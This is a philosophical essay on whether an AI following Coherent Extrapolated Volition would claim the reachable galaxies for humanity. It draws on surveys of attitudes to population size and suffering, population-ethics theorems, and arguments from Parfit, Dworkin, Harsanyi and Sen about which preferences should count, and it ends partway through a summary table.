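Even some people who like the idea of expanding into space have reservations. In *A Human Reaction*, Lykins (2025) surveyed 33 visitors approached at a space exhibition in Chicago, including only those who said that expansion was a good idea, at least under some conditions. Most were American, with a few from countries such as Mexico, England and the Netherlands. Nearly 30 per cent thought that humanity was not ready, often because it had not yet dealt with climate change, inequality or war.

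Twenty-five of the visitors ranked the advances they hoped to see in their lifetimes, leaving out any they did not want. Nineteen included a crewed expedition out of the Solar System, though only two ranked it first. Thirteen included a colony on Mars. Lykins set out to study committed "space expansionists", who believe that moving into space will solve many of Earth's problems, but found nobody who fully fit the description.

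If people wanted humanity to put Earth in order first, humanity would lose little, since even a million-year delay would put very few galaxies out of reach. It would lose far more if people wanted everyone to wait until humanity had no serious problems left, and that never happened.

### How many people there should be

On average, the 403 Americans who rated their hope for space settlement were mildly in favour of it, but they slightly preferred a smaller population to a larger one. They compared two civilisations, each lasting a million years, one with a billion people in every generation and the other with ten billion. The people in both were equally happy, and neither civilisation suffered from overpopulation, shortages or environmental damage. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), the average answer was 3.56, slightly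 below the midpoint of 4.

Among the 74 respondents who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 25 said it would have more resources, 22 said it would be less crowded, 10 mentioned overpopulation and 8 mentioned the environment, even though the question had ruled out most of these problems. Their answers may therefore reflect a dislike of crowded planets, which would not be a reason to oppose people living in distant galaxies. Only five said that humans were overrated. Another 125 respondents were indifferent, and some of them may also have thought that the larger civilisation would be better if it could avoid such problems.

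Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested the same question more carefully. They told participants that the civilisations would have several Earth-like planets, and excluded anyone who said they had not accepted the assumptions. The remaining 789 Americans, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, compared two populations, one ten times the size of the other. Some participants compared happy populations and the others unhappy ones, then everyone compared populations whose lives were exactly neutral. In the average ratings below, anything above 4 favours the larger population.

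| Populations compared | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

People preferred 10,000 happy inhabitants to 1,000, but on average they preferred one billion to ten billion. When the researchers asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million, about the population of a large city. Some people still mentioned crowding in their comments, so the safeguards did not entirely work.

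Another of their experiments suggests that people care more about the quality of lives than the number. On a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), 213 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with a series of larger ones. The largest had a billion people at +50, and so 500,000 times as much total happiness. Participants still leaned towards the 1,000, which they wouldn't have done if they thought value was linear in the number of happy people. On a scale where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the billion, the average was 2.91 among those told to follow their first instinct and 3.55 among those told to think hard.

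In other studies, people were more favourable to large populations. Caviola and colleagues describe a study by the economist Dean Spears in which participants ranked a population of ten billion people against one of "many more". Forty-six per cent thought the larger population was better if everyone had an excellent life, and 35 per cent thought so if everyone had a good one. When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding a single very happy person to a world of ten billion people with neutral lives, the average answer was 4.74, where 4 meant the world was as good as before. The average was 5.64 for adding the same person to an empty world. People seem to see some value in an extra happy life, but less when many people already exist.

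The ideal of 1.5 million also doesn't limit humanity's total population, because the instructions left open whether other human populations existed elsewhere. A participant could have wanted a great many civilisations of that size. One around each of the 10^21 stars in Ord's lowest estimate would give 1.5 × 10^27 people.

### How much suffering people would accept

In the comparisons in the table, participants' preference for fewer unhappy people was stronger overall than their preference for more happy people, and it grew as the populations got larger. Caviola and colleagues call this "asymmetric scope sensitivity".

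In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues from this pattern that governments that represented their citizens would put preventing a huge miserable population ahead of creating a huge happy one. The center, which advocates making the reduction of suffering a priority, adds that the difference may be even greater for populations of trillions or more, but acknowledges that the study did not include any that large.

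The ratings for neutral lives give reason to doubt that extrapolation. Between the smallest and largest comparisons, the rating for unhappy lives fell by 0.72 points, but the rating for neutral lives fell by 1.17. A general dislike of very large populations could explain why people objected more to misery as the numbers grew. The scale may understate the drop for unhappy lives, since their rating was already low and had less room to fall. Even so, the stronger overall reaction to unhappy lives is better supported than the prediction that it will keep growing.

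The amount of suffering people will tolerate depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people who were all either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, participants thought that about 76 per cent had to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. When both feelings were mild and participants accepted that they were equally intense, the average fell to 62 per cent.

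People want much more happiness relative to suffering when they imagine creating the world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a pilot study in which 172 people said what mix of happy and unhappy people a new world would need before they would press a button to create it. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In an even smaller pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people could press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind.

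These ratios roughly answer Gottlieb's question of how many happy inhabitants would justify a world with 100 extreme sufferers. The first experiment suggests about 300, the pilot with 172 people suggests 10,000, and nearly everyone in the pilot with 14 people would say that no number is enough. That last view may not be rare, though samples this small cannot show how common it is. The Center for Reducing Suffering also cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45 per cent would not accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for any number of extra happy years. An AI that created new populations on humanity's behalf would be closer to the person pressing the button than to someone judging a world that already exists.

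When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world, however, participants thought that adding an extremely happy person was about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that this seems to contradict the greater weight people gave to suffering elsewhere, and that it is hard to keep wording from affecting the results of surveys like these. People may also use different standards to judge a change than to judge a whole world.

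Tegmark also asked what a future civilisation should strive for. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about a third of respondents ranked minimising suffering highest, making it the most popular aim. The sample is again biased towards the institute's readers, but the result at least suggests that people who want to shape the far future do not think only about expansion.

### From ten billion people to 20 billion galaxies

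All these answers concern scenarios that are tiny by cosmic standards. If a generation lasts 30 years, ten billion people in every generation for a million years is about 3 × 10^14 lives, or 3 per cent of the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's biological estimate for a single planet. None of the studies asked people to choose between one galaxy and many, or to say what should happen in a galaxy that no human would ever visit.

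Many people may have no settled view on such questions. When the 403 Americans rated whether humanity would still exist in a thousand years, the average was 5.36 out of 7. The average was 4.19 for a million years, and 3.97 for whether the average person's life would be better then than it is today. The last two averages are near the midpoint. Strong disagreement can produce such averages, but many individual answers were near the midpoint too. Nearly all the participants in these studies lived in the United States or Britain, which together have about one in twenty of the world's people.

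Given those limits, the evidence suggests that the wishes for expansion, for a larger population and for no suffering are separate and would make very different claims on the universe. Expansion has mild support, mostly for reasons that settling a small part of the Milky Way could satisfy. To that extent, the surveys favour the small-cost argument. Concern about suffering seems stronger and would apply in every galaxy, though acting on it might still take few resources.

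The wish for a larger population has the least support, but it could lead to the largest claim on space. Of the 403 Americans, 34 strongly preferred the civilisation of ten billion, and 23 of those, about 6 per cent of the sample, said this was because there would be more happy people. If they kept that view at every scale, they would want as much of the universe as they could get. People who disliked crowding would have little reason to stop them from filling distant galaxies, and people who were indifferent might not try.

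## Would idealised wishes claim more or less than present ones?

Many of the people who answered the surveys have probably never thought about what should happen in distant galaxies. An AI that followed CEV would try to work out what they would want after learning and thinking far more than they ever will. They might want something in every galaxy, or they might still want nothing in the distant ones.

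### What extrapolation changes

Arbital's summary of CEV lists three idealisations, and the first is to add knowledge. Ana would learn that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and that an AI could fill them with happy people, hedonium or paperclips.

Some of Ana's existing wishes might then turn out to apply to those galaxies. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, the man who wanted the diamond, as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a solar system but still wouldn't want an AI to cover one in paperclips. Similarly, if Ana hates cruelty, she may only need to learn that it could happen in other galaxies to want none there. But if she thinks of empty galaxies as scenery, learning how many there are may not make her want to do anything with them.

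The second change is to consider more arguments. Arbital's example is a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family but gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Ana might come to accept that a happy life is worth as much in another galaxy as in her own city, but she would also hear the reply that nobody is worse off if a possible person is never born. Hearing every argument would enlarge her wishes only if the arguments for larger wishes were better.

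The third change is greater self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing how much bitterness motivated the campaign. Self-knowledge could enlarge Ana's wishes if she discovered that she ignores distant galaxies only because she can't picture them. It could shrink the wishes of a keen supporter of space settlement if he discovered that he mainly wants to beat a rival country.

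Yudkowsky has three informal measures of how far an AI could trust an idealised wish. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Ana would want to settle the galaxies after some courses of reflection but not after others. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she would regret both a full universe and an empty one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the person as they are now, and it is large if Ana would want something in the galaxies that she cannot yet understand.

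### Reasons to expect larger wishes

People find it hard to feel the difference between a million lives and a billion, and an idealised person presumably would not. But when Caviola and colleagues asked people to think hard, this weakened but did not eliminate their preference for a tiny, blissful civilisation over a huge, happy one. Better reasoning about numbers might therefore not be enough to make people want the whole universe. Knowing more could also remove objections to large populations based on a fear of crowding.

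Ana might also want more than she now expects because people get used to what they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a near-perfect future to the mirage of an oasis that recedes as a traveller approaches. People often think life would be almost ideal with one more thing, then find they want something else. The inhabitants of a common-sense utopia might likewise come to see how much better their world could be, and an idealised Ana could foresee this. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that people could be content in a future that had lost most of its potential value, and might even alter their own preferences so that mediocre circumstances satisfied them.

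### Ignoring lives that a choice does not affect

A more formal argument for larger wishes begins with the modest principle that people comparing two outcomes should be able to ignore anyone who exists and is equally well off in both. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) call this existence independence in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*. They imagine colonists who settle near a distant star and permanently lose contact with Earth. If the colonists accept existence independence, they can decide what is best without knowing how many people live on Earth or how happy those people are.

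To see what happens without the principle, suppose a parent can either help a disabled child or use the same resources to raise a second child. Helping the first child gives the parent a lifetime well-being of 6 and the child 5. Having the second child gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second 6. A life at 0 is neither worth living nor worse than having no experiences.

Someone who ranks outcomes by average well-being must also count the mathematician Euclid, who died more than two thousand years ago. On this view, what the parent should do depends on how happy Euclid was. If his well-being was 4, helping the first child gives an average of 5 and having a second child gives an average of 4, so helping is better. If his well-being was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having a second child is better.

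Many survey respondents seemed to value extra people less when many already existed, and a view like that runs into a similar problem. In another of Blackorby and colleagues' examples, adding a person to a population of three or fewer is good if the person's well-being is above 0, but adding one to a larger population is good only if it is above 9. Euclid's own well-being is the same either way, so it can be left out. Having the second child then scores 12, and helping the first child scores 11. If historians found that Euclid had an equally happy twin, the second child would be the fifth person instead of the fourth, and the score for having that child would fall by 9 to 3. Helping the first child would still score 11, so it would become the better choice.

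Blackorby and colleagues combine existence independence with four basic assumptions about a complete ranking of outcomes:

- If two outcomes contain the same people, and one of them is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is the better outcome.
- Gradual changes in well-being never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- It makes no difference which particular people have which levels of well-being.
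- For every population, there is a level of well-being at which adding one more person, without affecting anyone else, makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

Only one family of views satisfies all five conditions. On these views, the value of an outcome is

*V* = Σ [*g*(*u*) − *g*(*c*)]

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives, *u* is a person's lifetime well-being, and *c* is a fixed "critical level" that a life must exceed for its addition to be an improvement. The function *g* rises with well-being and can give extra weight to people who are badly off. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, had already used a related condition about the dead to single out the same family.

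These views are linear in the number of equally good lives. Suppose *g*(*u*) is *u* and the critical level *c* is 2. A galaxy of ten people at 6 then has a value of 10 × (6 − 2) = 40, and a hundred such galaxies have a value of 4,000. If the ten people were at 1 instead, each galaxy would have a value of −10 and a hundred would have −1,000. So someone with such a view could want as many settled galaxies as possible, or none, depending on how good life there would be and how high the critical level is.

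Every view in this family has a serious drawback. If the critical level is zero or lower, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any given population of people with wonderful lives. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. If the critical level is above zero, creating a miserable person can be better than creating many people with mildly good lives, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 2, for example, one person at −1 contributes −3, whereas ten people at 1 contribute −10. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no view can satisfy all five conditions and avoid both conclusions. They would keep existence independence and accept the sadistic conclusion, but someone could reasonably give up existence independence to avoid the sadistic conclusion.

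The result also applies only to impartial views about well-being. It excludes someone who especially wants their own descendants to spread, because they care which people exist, and someone who wants galaxies to stay wild, because they care about more than well-being. The argument therefore implies a linear wish for Ana only if reflection makes her care impartially about all lives and convinces her that unaffected people are irrelevant.

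### When most lives are beyond reach

Even if Ana rejected existence independence and cared about average well-being, she might still want more galaxies, valuing them in proportion to their number. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show how this can happen when a large "background population" exists whatever she chooses. A view is additive if the value of a world is a sum to which each life contributes independently, as in the formula above. Averaging is not additive, but it ranks outcomes as an additive view would when the background population is large enough.

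Their theorem for averages works as follows. Let *c* be the average well-being of the background population, and let *V* be the sum of everyone's well-being minus *c*. If population X has a higher *V* than population Y, then adding a large enough background population to each gives X the higher average as well. An earlier version of the paper, by Tarsney and Thomas (2022), includes a formula for a background size that is always sufficient. Writing *n* for the number of people in a population, the background must contain more than

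[*n*(X) × *V*(Y) − *n*(Y) × *V*(X)] / [*V*(X) − *V*(Y)]

people.

Suppose that Y is a single galaxy with ten people at well-being 9, that X is a hundred galaxies, each with ten people at 6, and that the background average is 2. Then *V*(Y) is 10 × 7 = 70 and *V*(X) is 1,000 × 4 = 4,000. The formula gives 30,000/3,930, or about 7.6, so eight background people are enough for X to have the higher overall average. The table shows the average well-being of everyone, including the background population.

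| Background population | One galaxy at 9 | 100 galaxies at 6 | 200 galaxies at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 people | 6.12 | 5.97 | 5.99 |
| 8 people | 5.89 | 5.97 | 5.98 |
| 1 million people | 2.00007 | 2.00400 | 2.00798 |

With no background population, the single galaxy is best, and a second hundred galaxies at 6 adds nothing to the average. With a background of a million, a hundred galaxies raise the average by about 0.004, and two hundred raise it by almost exactly twice as much. Someone who cared only about the average would then value additional galaxies almost linearly.

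Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, and for several egalitarian views. In the 2022 version, they also describe an exception, a view that multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each step from the worst-off person to the best-off.

How much this matters for wishes about galaxies depends on the size of the real background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 5 × 10^20 vertebrates may have lived on Earth in the last 500 million years, assuming that 10^13 were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died and were replaced each year. That is far more than the number of humans alive today, but far fewer than the 10^35 biological humans that Bostrom estimates could live around the reachable stars.

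Earth's past animals alone would give someone who cared about average well-being little reason to want other galaxies. If the animals' average well-being was about zero, adding 10^22 happy people would bring the overall average to 95 per cent of the happy people's level. On Bostrom's assumptions about habitable planets, ten million stars would be enough for them, about a ten-thousandth of a low estimate of the number in the Milky Way.

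Aliens could make the background population much larger. Tarsney and Thomas cite evidence that the whole universe is at least 154 times the size of the reachable part, so if life is common, more than 99 per cent of that life should be permanently out of reach. They take no position on whether aliens exist. If aliens exist and are very happy, their average happiness would set a high critical level, so anyone who wanted to raise the average would prefer an empty galaxy to one full of people who were happy but less happy than the aliens.

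A person could avoid these results by ignoring everyone their choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better and can bring people with the same values into conflict. In their example, two people choose in turn, and each wants the highest average among those who live from then on. The first can create either one person at 0, who will die before the second chooses, or one at −1, who will live later. The second can create either three people at 5 or one at 6.

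If the first chooser creates the life at 0, the second will ignore it and create one person at 6, which the first counts as an average of 3. If the first chooser creates the life at −1, the second will create three people at 5 to raise the average, which comes to 3.5. The first chooser therefore creates the worse life, although both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three at 5.

This is a good objection to a theory of what makes the world better that ignores unaffected lives. It is weaker against Ana if she wants humanity to do well and has never wanted to improve the average of the universe.

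### How much agreement an AI would need

However large Ana's wishes became, an AI following CEV would act on them only so far as other people's idealised wishes agreed. A wish counts for more as more people share it, feel strongly about it or have a settled philosophy behind it, and for less as more people oppose it. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

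He requires more agreement for steering the future than for blocking an outcome, but he gives no percentage for either. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures than a wide one, but more agreement to bring about a narrow range than a wide one. A wish to prevent something weakens more slowly with distance and spread than a wish to make it happen.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open wherever humanity's decisions are unpredictable. He gives the example of an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, if people might one day care greatly about distant galaxies, the AI should keep those galaxies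 available rather than start filling them. Even a long wait would put few galaxies out of reach.

Under these rules, an AI would need very broad agreement to put human descendants around every star, because that is a very specific future. It would need equally broad agreement to fill the universe with hedonium, but much less to forbid it. The rules would therefore reduce many expansive claims while making it easier to ban particular uses of matter, even when a ban would mean giving up just as much.

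Later in the same text, Yudkowsky comes to regard these rules about agreement as features that a pleasant future might have, which may or may not belong in the AI's initial instructions. He worries that if the AI always had to compromise, people could hardly ever replace the programmers' starting rules with better ones, so he thinks a strong enough consensus should be able to rewrite the starting rules completely.

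### What happens when people disagree or don't care

According to Arbital, an AI should ignore areas where people's idealised wishes fail to cohere. If half of humanity wanted distant galaxies settled and the other half wanted them left wild, humanity as a whole might have no claim on them. This would support the small-cost argument if the AI also had another instruction. Under Bostrom's moral permissibility proposal, for example, the AI could put the galaxies to the morally best use, because humanity would have no shared wish for a different one.

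If the AI followed CEV alone, the galaxies could be wasted or claimed by whoever arrived first because of the same disagreement. An AI that lets people choose their own pizza toppings might also let them choose their own galaxies. Most of the moral value could then be lost, even though humanity had never agreed on any use for the galaxies.

A small minority with an expansive wish could get more if most other people were indifferent than if they disagreed. Arbital considers how to help two people who want juice when you can bring only one kind. If no kind suits both, you could look for one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, perhaps tossing a coin to decide whose preference comes first. If most people remained as indifferent to distant galaxies as Ana is now, an AI that reasoned like this might give the galaxies to the few who wanted them.

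### People who would refuse to be idealised

Some people might not want anyone to act on the wishes they would have after long reflection. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's, but you would probably buy the present anyway.

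MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would see their idealised selves as undesirably alien, doubt that reflection would change them much, or think the idea of reflecting on what is good is confused. Even a patient explanation might not help, which they compare to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

An AI following CEV would not need Ana to accept her idealised self's advice. However, Yudkowsky wants the AI to include only the desires she would want it to include, so her reluctance could still limit how far it extrapolated her wishes. He also thinks that a person helping someone else should stop where that person would no longer readily agree. If they have heard the argument and still disagree, the helper should defer to them. Yudkowsky does not apply this limit to an AI, partly because he introduced it to guard against people's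 unreliable guesses and their tendency to meddle.

If the AI respected people's refusal to reflect, those whose present wishes are modest would probably keep them. A common-sense utopia around the Sun might give them nearly everything they wanted, with almost no moral loss. But people with very large wishes could also keep them by refusing to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some people to allow only reflection that preserves a favourite starting point, such as environmentalism, a religion or an overwhelming concern for biological humans. Someone who kept wishing for an untouched universe, or for one without digital minds, could be asking the AI to give up nearly all of the moral optimum.

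### Would people's values converge?

We have some reason to hope that reflection would bring people closer together. Many moral disagreements may be disagreements about facts, as when two people differ over legalising euthanasia because they expect it to have different effects on society. Others may come from mistakes that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. A superintelligence could correct both kinds. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have also moved in a similar direction in much of the world.

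MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough for most people to converge on what is best and want to bring it about. People now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for. A life designed to maximise pleasure might become unvarying bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who values satisfied desires would consider that a poor life.

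People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which the Church had previously endorsed. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement reached this way might not last among people who no longer needed one another's trade or approval.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction can leave them far apart. With advanced technology, people could also redesign their own minds and take advice from very different AIs, which would give them more ways to diverge. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together, but good arguments might lead people towards similar views, particularly if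 there are moral truths to discover.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think realism makes convergence more likely but far from certain. The truth might be so strange that people would not want to act on it. Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would demand too much of them, just as some prefer not to hear how much they ought to give to charity. If externalists are right that belief and motivation have no necessary connection, everyone might discover the moral truth and still not care about it.

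CEV would partly overcome the first obstacle, because the AI could work out what Ana would want if she knew the truth, even if she would rather not learn it. It would not overcome the second, because if an idealised Ana knew that hedonium was best and still preferred a universe of poets and explorers, that preference would be her idealised wish.

Moral antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. On the simplest version that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, an outcome is better from a person's point of view if that person prefers it, and people prefer different things. A more sophisticated version appeals to what each person would prefer after idealisation, but antirealists have little reason to expect everyone to idealise in the same way. For example, people might give different weights to intuition and simplicity, or set different limits on how far their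 values may change.

Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, might want very different universes. To want the same one, they would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it, and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these unsettled choices "free parameters" and consider agreement on all of them extremely unlikely.

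CEV would reduce one source of divergence by applying the same process to everyone, but people would still start from different values. Those differences matter more if a universe that falls slightly short of someone's ideal loses much of its value by their standard. If another person judged Ana's ideal universe to be 99 per cent as good as their own, the two would hardly need to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much larger losses because they think the best uses of matter are far better than almost all others. Their case against convergence is therefore strongest if that conjecture is right.

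### When a vast claim costs nothing

If people's idealised wishes converged on the moral optimum, humanity would claim the entire reachable universe. Premise 4 of the small-cost argument would then be false, because people would want far more than a small region. The argument's conclusion would still be true, because people would want exactly what morality recommends and the moral loss would be zero.

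If some chain of moral reasoning is so compelling that any open-minded person must accept it, Yudkowsky expects CEV to find it. He does not think this will happen, and he thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single grand theory of what people should care about.

Convergence would also have to include motivation. Ana would need to want whatever is best, rather than just the good things she already likes. If she simply wanted to help the poor, discovering that something else was morally best might not change her wishes.

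Some supporters of CEV are optimistic for a less demanding reason. They expect selfish desires to be satisfied almost immediately in so large a universe, leaving nearly all of it for the welfare of other minds. They also suggest that an AI that extrapolated only one generous person's wishes might reach the same result as one that extrapolated everyone's, because that person would want everyone's wishes to count. Arbital similarly suggests that people might agree on a fair procedure for deciding what to do with the galaxies while still disagreeing about the answer, just as two scientists can disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it.

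This optimism depends on selfish wants being quickly satisfied, but desires for status and for copies of oneself may not be. Even if private wants took only one galaxy, people could still lose most of the achievable moral value by creating the wrong minds in the others.

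## Should wishes about places no one will visit count?

A defender of the small-cost argument could accept that people have wishes about other galaxies but deny that an AI should act on them. If only wishes about people's own lives counted, premise 4 would be much easier to believe. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways of excluding wishes about anything else. They were thinking of more ordinary cases, such as a stranger's illness or a neighbour's choice of book, and were mostly asking what makes a life go well or which preferences a society should add up.

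### Parfit's stranger

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines meeting a stranger on a train. She tells him about her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again. In Appendix I, *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the stranger instead has a disease that people believe to be fatal. Parfit wants the stranger to recover, and some time after they part the stranger does, but Parfit never hears of it.

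What Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory holds that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils all of that person's desires, whatever they are about. The stranger's recovery would therefore make Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory. A more plausible alternative, which he calls the Success Theory, counts only a person's desires about their own life.

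It isn't always clear which desires those are. Parfit imagines being an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. Parfit thinks the exile would only be redescribing this wish if he said he wanted to live the life of someone whose children flourish, though that sounds like a desire about himself. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, if an avalanche kills one of the exile's children and he never learns of it, his own life goes no worse.

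Suppose a man makes mistakes in raising his children, and their lives go badly as a result. On the Success Theory, this makes his own life worse, even if it happens after his death, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Parfit says something similar about Venice. If a man merely wants the city to survive, a flood that destroys it after he dies is not bad for him. But if he spent fifty years trying to save it, the flood means he worked in vain. Parfit finds it defensible, though not certain, that the man's life has then gone less well.

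The Success Theory would count a person's wish for a distant galaxy to stay wild if she had campaigned for it all her life, but not if she would simply like it to, because then she has no personal stake in what happens there. An AI that used this test might have to give a few devoted campaigners more say than billions of people who cared mildly.

### Personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar line for politics in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he calls a preference personal if it is about what its holder does or gets, and external if it is about what others do or get. He argued that a society that owes everyone equal concern should ignore external preferences when it distributes goods and opportunities, because otherwise it would count some people's interests more than once.

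Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last unclaimed galaxy. Ten other people want nothing for themselves but would like Ben to have it, because they share his religion. If an AI adds up all twelve preferences, Ben wins eleven to one. He has one interest at stake, just as Ana does, but the AI has counted it eleven times.

External preferences can also be hostile. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin discusses the University of Texas Law School, which in 1945 turned away a black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed only whites to attend. Dworkin imagines an admissions committee with no prejudice that defends the exclusion by arguing that it serves the general welfare. Law firms would lose business if they hired black lawyers, and former students would give the school less money if it admitted a black student. The committee might be right about these effects, but the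 total welfare calculation goes against Sweatt only because other people don't want black lawyers. By acting on it, the committee would enforce a prejudice it doesn't share.

### Harsanyi's exclusions

The economist John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude much less. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, he argues that what is good for people depends on their "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind.

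Harsanyi's idealisation is close to the one in CEV, but he doesn't expect it to make everyone kind. He says society must exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are among a person's true preferences. He argues that utilitarians help other people out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

Harsanyi later went much further. In a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he uses "extraneous" for desires about the distant future or "remote parts of the universe". He doubts that a theory of individual welfare needs a special rule against them, because sensible people will give them very low priority anyway. But he says society should certainly exclude them, with all other external preferences, when it adds up what everybody wants.

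Giving wishes about places no one will visit low priority would not keep their effect small, because once an AI had met people's more urgent wants, even a weak wish could determine how it used nearly everything left over. Discounting these wishes would have the same weakness. If they counted a thousandth as much as local wishes, local wishes would override them in every direct conflict, but most galaxies have no local wishes. To protect the moral optimum, the AI would have to ignore wishes about unvisited places completely or weigh them against moral value as well as against other wishes.

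### The liberal paradox

Wishes about other people's affairs raise another problem. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argues that society should leave some matters entirely to the individual, such as the colour of your own walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly, however "nosey" the majority is. Sen proves that even a very weak form of this principle can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

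In his example, two people called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings, from best to worst:

- **Lewd:** Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, no one reads it.
- **Prude:** no one reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.

Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it more, while Prude would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. If Lewd may decide about his own reading, Lewd reading the book is better than no one reading it. If Prude may decide about his own reading, no one reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome society picks, another is better.

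The same thing can happen with galaxies. Suppose expansionists control one of two galaxies and conservationists control the other. The expansionists want both settled, and the conservationists want both left wild. Each group scores 1 if its own galaxy goes the way it wants and 3 if the other group's galaxy does, perhaps because each most wants to see its rivals give in.

| Expansionists' galaxy | Conservationists' galaxy | Expansionists' score | Conservationists' score |
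|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Wild | 1 | 1 |
| Wild | Settled | 3 | 3 |
| Settled | Settled | 4 | 0 |
| Wild | Wild | 0 | 4 |

If each group decides how to use its own galaxy, the result is the first row, because each gains a point by using its galaxy as it likes, whatever the other does. But both groups prefer the second row, where each must use its own galaxy in the way it hates. An AI that gave both groups more of what they wanted would therefore have to overrule each group's choice for its own galaxy. If the AI counted only their wishes about their own galaxies, the first row would be best for both groups and this conflict would disappear.

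Sen and Williams question whether the Pareto principle deserves its authority. If Mr A would like not to read a book, and would like even more that Ms B not read it, the greater strength of the second desire doesn't make it morally more important. They report the economist James Mirrlees's suggestion that society could ignore some of A's distress because A could decide not to be unhappy about B's reading. Redefining the rights may not remove their conflict with the Pareto principle. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the two can still conflict when the rights allow for people understanding the same events differently, as when one group sees a wilderness and another sees wasted space.

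### Which wishes survive

The table applies four restrictions to four wishes. The first three come from Parfit, Dworkin and Harsanyi's earlier essay, and the fourth from the galaxy version of Sen's paradox. The last column repeats the earlier estimates of moral loss, which assume ten billion people, 20 billion galaxies and value that is linear in resources.

| Wish | Only one's own life | Only what one does or gets | Nothing antisocial | Only one's own territory | Moral loss |
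|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To go on living | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Negligible |
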